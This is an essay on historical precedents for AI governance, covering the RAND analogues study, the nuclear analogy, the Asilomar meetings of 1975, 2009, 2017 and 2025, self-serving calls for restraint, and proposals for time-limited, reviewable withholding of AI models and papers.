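In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that the best precedent depends on how dangerous AI is, how much it costs to build, and whether it needs physical equipment that someone can control. Dangerous AI that needs scarce equipment might suit international inspection like that for uranium, and low-risk AI the mostly private governance of the internet. For dangerous AI that many people can build, Vermeer prefers shared norms like those in genetic engineering to export controls like those on encryption. The encryption controls hurt American companies and didn't stop determined users from obtaining strong encryption.

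An AI ability can move from one category to another within months, as Mythos's hacking skills did in 2026, so rules that suit an ability when it first appears may be useless by the time a legislature passes them.

Vermeer argues that the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA succeeded because the research community was small and shared norms, the technical question was narrow, and everyone understood the pause to be temporary. Restraint failed with the editing of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. His work broke Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known about it without stopping it. Vermeer infers that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, and notes that many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause promptly ignored it.

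Agreement probably helps, but these cases do not show that it is enough. In 2018, a single scientist went ahead despite widespread warnings. The 1974 moratorium also had the support of funders and of a company that sold the enzymes, and its success may owe as much to them as to shared norms.

The study also relies on a flattering account of Asilomar. It quotes Paul Berg as saying that the meeting encouraged nonscientists to join in, despite complaints of exclusion. It cites the Soviet delegates' support for the final agreement as a sign of scientific unity, even though some of them took part in a secret weapons programme.

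### The nuclear analogy and the warning to experts

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works differ on secrecy. Katja Grace found that Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord cited the spies in the Manhattan Project to argue that secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind for AI developers to put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe thought secrecy could damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires.

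Critics of the nuclear analogy reply that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger. Hatz answers that such differences can make a comparison useful. For example, uranium is easier to count than copies of a program, so AI inspections might focus on computer chips. This is a fair reason to study the nuclear case. But if similarities and differences both count as useful, almost no finding could show that the analogy had failed. The analogy can suggest a policy, but it is not evidence that the policy would work.

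Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, drew a warning for experts from the same history. His two examples were the race against a German bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, believed he was working to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate found four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones. Officials classified the estimate above top secret, which helped the false belief survive.

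Belfield advised AI experts to check that a rival is really racing, to be careful when someone stresses secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily. Scientists were essential to building the atomic bomb, but they lost much of their influence once the project was under way. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 others petitioned President Truman over the bomb's use against Japan, but the petition never reached him.

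The advice about influence seems sound, since experts are hardest to replace before a project is funded and under way. The evidence about secrecy is weaker. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, and officials pressed him not to explain why. But one of Belfield's readers pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information and stayed. Their commitment to the work may have influenced them more than official secrecy did.

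### Asilomar as a template

AI researchers have copied the 1975 meeting more directly than any other precedent. In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met at Asilomar, chosen partly for its symbolism. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, nearly all of them AI researchers. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the participants doubted people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale and suggested telling the public how unlikely this was.

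The field's leading experts used Asilomar's example to offer reassurance, and they had no pause in research to discuss. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Five years afterwards, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*). Reassurance can serve a profession's interests, just as a warning can, though the panel's doubts were understandable at a time when many researchers found progress disappointing.

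The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, held a larger meeting there in January 2017. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, counted 150 participants, including Elon Musk, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and Alphabet's chairman, Eric Schmidt. The organisers collected existing proposals into a list, surveyed the guests, revised the list in small groups and surveyed everyone again. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

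A 90% rule produces agreement by dropping whatever people disagree about. It also measures agreement only among the guests, and the organisers describe such conferences as invitation-only in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology, thought the meeting more inclusive than that of 1975 but called its principles "weak and speculative". The NIH could impose the DNA rules on laboratories it funded, but no funder had similar power to impose these principles on AI companies.

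*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) compares the narrow agenda of the 1975 Asilomar conference with the European Commission's expert group on AI, which removed "red lines" from its guidelines. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes how the biologists announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it. An AI company that publishes voluntary limits may likewise avoid limits imposed by others, even if it intends to keep its own.

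The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting tried to include a wider range of people than the original had. About a fifth of the participants were younger researchers, and some came from China and the Global South, which had no part in the 1975 meeting. The meeting's most detailed appeal concerned AI in biotechnology and proposed ways to prevent its misuse. But Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetically modified crops, objected that the organisers had again selected the participants and met behind closed doors. Cobb reports that even with this wider group, the meeting barely discussed gain-of-function research, which the organisers had proposed as a topic.

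### What is different about AI

Most of the biologists at Asilomar worked for public institutions. According to Quartz, Berg thought this had helped them meet and speak openly, and observed that most AI scientists work for companies. These companies also sell the technology they warn about. Ethyl and the cigarette makers had a simple interest in denying that their products did harm. An AI company's warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, or it may advertise a powerful product and lead to rules that suit the company. The company's commercial interest is therefore a weaker guide to whether it is exaggerating or understating the danger.

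Another difference is that AI models can be copied. When a model runs only on a company's own computers, the company can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once other people have copied the model itself, nobody can recall it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI could also make the spread of dangerous knowledge irreversible, and that openness may favour attackers in biology. This strengthens the case for delay, because a company can release a model later but cannot take it back once released. That advantage disappears when someone else releases an equally capable model. Restricting access also concentrates power and may slow the search for defences.

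A withheld model is also hard for outsiders to study. Clair Patterson could measure lead in polar ice without Ethyl's permission, and Herbert Needleman could collect children's teeth without asking an oil company. Anyone can similarly test a public AI model, but outsiders need the company's consent to check whether a withheld model is dangerous enough to justify withholding it. The company is then in much the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled both the secret information and the evidence for keeping it secret.

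Many of the loudest warnings, however, come from people who do not work for AI companies. In October 2026, two of the researchers known as the "godfathers" of AI signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment measures (Landymore, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, 2026). The month before, mathematicians had expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, faced calls to declare an emergency (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, 2026). The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have also given warnings, and Perrigo reported in *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) that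 Jacob Coxon's resignation had drawn attention to them.

Teachers and actors also want limits on AI, which a plan to protect AI companies from competition does not explain. But outsiders have interests of their own, such as jobs, grants and influence. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about Cold War arms-control experts. Two of them, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, became known as independent critics of a weapon while they held contracts with weapons makers. Matias promotes independent testing of AI and admits that this is also an argument for paying independent testers. Such interests are a reason to check warnings from companies and outsiders alike.

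### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The reason for choosing a historical case can shape the lesson drawn from it. Vermeer chose four technologies mainly because influential people had already proposed copying the rules governing them. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so a writer who found nothing worth recommending would not appear among the 43. Belfield picked two races that turned out to be imaginary. Likewise, a collection of cases in which restraint protected an incumbent shows that this happens and how, but not how often.

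In an invented example, people make 900 calls for restraint over a century, and historians know about nine of them. Six of the nine protected the people who made them. The table shows two scenarios that would each produce this record.

| | Self-serving calls are common | Self-serving calls are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving calls | 600 of 900 (67%) | 60 of 900 (7%) |
| Chance that historians learn of a self-serving call | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
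| Chance that they learn of any other call | 1 in 100 | 1 in 280 |
| Expected known cases | 6 self-serving, 3 others | 6 self-serving, 3 others |

The nine cases are about equally likely whether self-serving calls for restraint are rare or common, so they should hardly change anyone's opinion about which is true.

The historical record could also be biased in either direction. Self-serving calls for restraint may be overrepresented, because lawsuits made the tobacco companies' files public and scandals attract historians. But a company that quietly persuades a scientist to drop a paper may leave no trace, so the true share of self-serving calls could be higher than the famous cases suggest.

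A better study would start from a list made before anyone knew how the cases would end. It might cover every manuscript that editors sent to Gregory Breit's wartime committee, or every request to delay publication that a group of software makers sent in one year. Researchers would draw cases from the list at random, including requests that everyone obeyed and forgot. One team would judge whether the people who asked for restraint had gained from it. Another, without seeing those judgements, would decide whether the feared harm was real.

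The cryptography papers that the NSA reviewed come close to such a list, but review was voluntary, so authors could choose not to submit their work. A rate from cryptography in 1980 would also be a poor guide to AI companies in 2026. For AI, the equivalent would be a log of every model, paper and test result that a company decided to hold back, with the date and the reason. Regulators could require companies to keep this log even if the public could not read it.

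### Restraint without a standing veto

Nobody knows how common self-serving restraint is, so a sensible rule should limit the damage whether it is common or rare. American courts faced a similar problem with film censorship. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to go to court within a short fixed period and prove the case there. The judge then had to decide promptly. The censor could delay a film in the meantime, but banning it required the court's approval. The judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 applied the same standard to encryption software.

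An AI company could adopt a version of this for research papers. It might hold a paper back for 90 days, after which the author could publish unless outside reviewers agreed to an extension. The company would have to justify each extension with a new argument and publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details. The author could appeal to different reviewers.

Letting a restriction on release expire automatically would be reckless for a model that nobody can recall once it is released. For such a model, the deadline could instead transfer the decision from the company to the reviewers while the model stayed private.

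Who enforces such limits matters as much as how long they last. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends controlling access through the large computing resources that advanced AI needs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments or firms could use control over hardware against competitors and legitimate researchers, and argues that no single government, vendor or regulator should hold sole authority. But if several bodies each had a veto, any one of them could wrongly block access, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, so a majority vote among them would be safer.

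Some AI companies already use parts of this approach, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Earlier example | Nearest use in AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | 90-day limit on silence about software flaws | Anthropic's deadlines for flaws its models find, though it announced none for its limits on Mythos |
| Outside review | Cambridge's citizens' board on DNA research | METR's work inside Anthropic, which the company can redact but not veto |
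| Appeal | The five-member panel proposed for cryptography papers | A customer's lawsuit against the export order of June 2026 |
| Published reasons | The risk assessments that Inglesby and Lipsitch requested for virus research | The long model card for Mythos; the government did not publish its June order |

There is little evidence yet about how well these safeguards work in AI. Outside review has the most promising record, because Anthropic said it had met its warning threshold soon after METR's review, though it may have decided this independently. Appeals have barely begun, and when Liam Byrne asked again for METR's full report, he had to ask the company that had just refused him.
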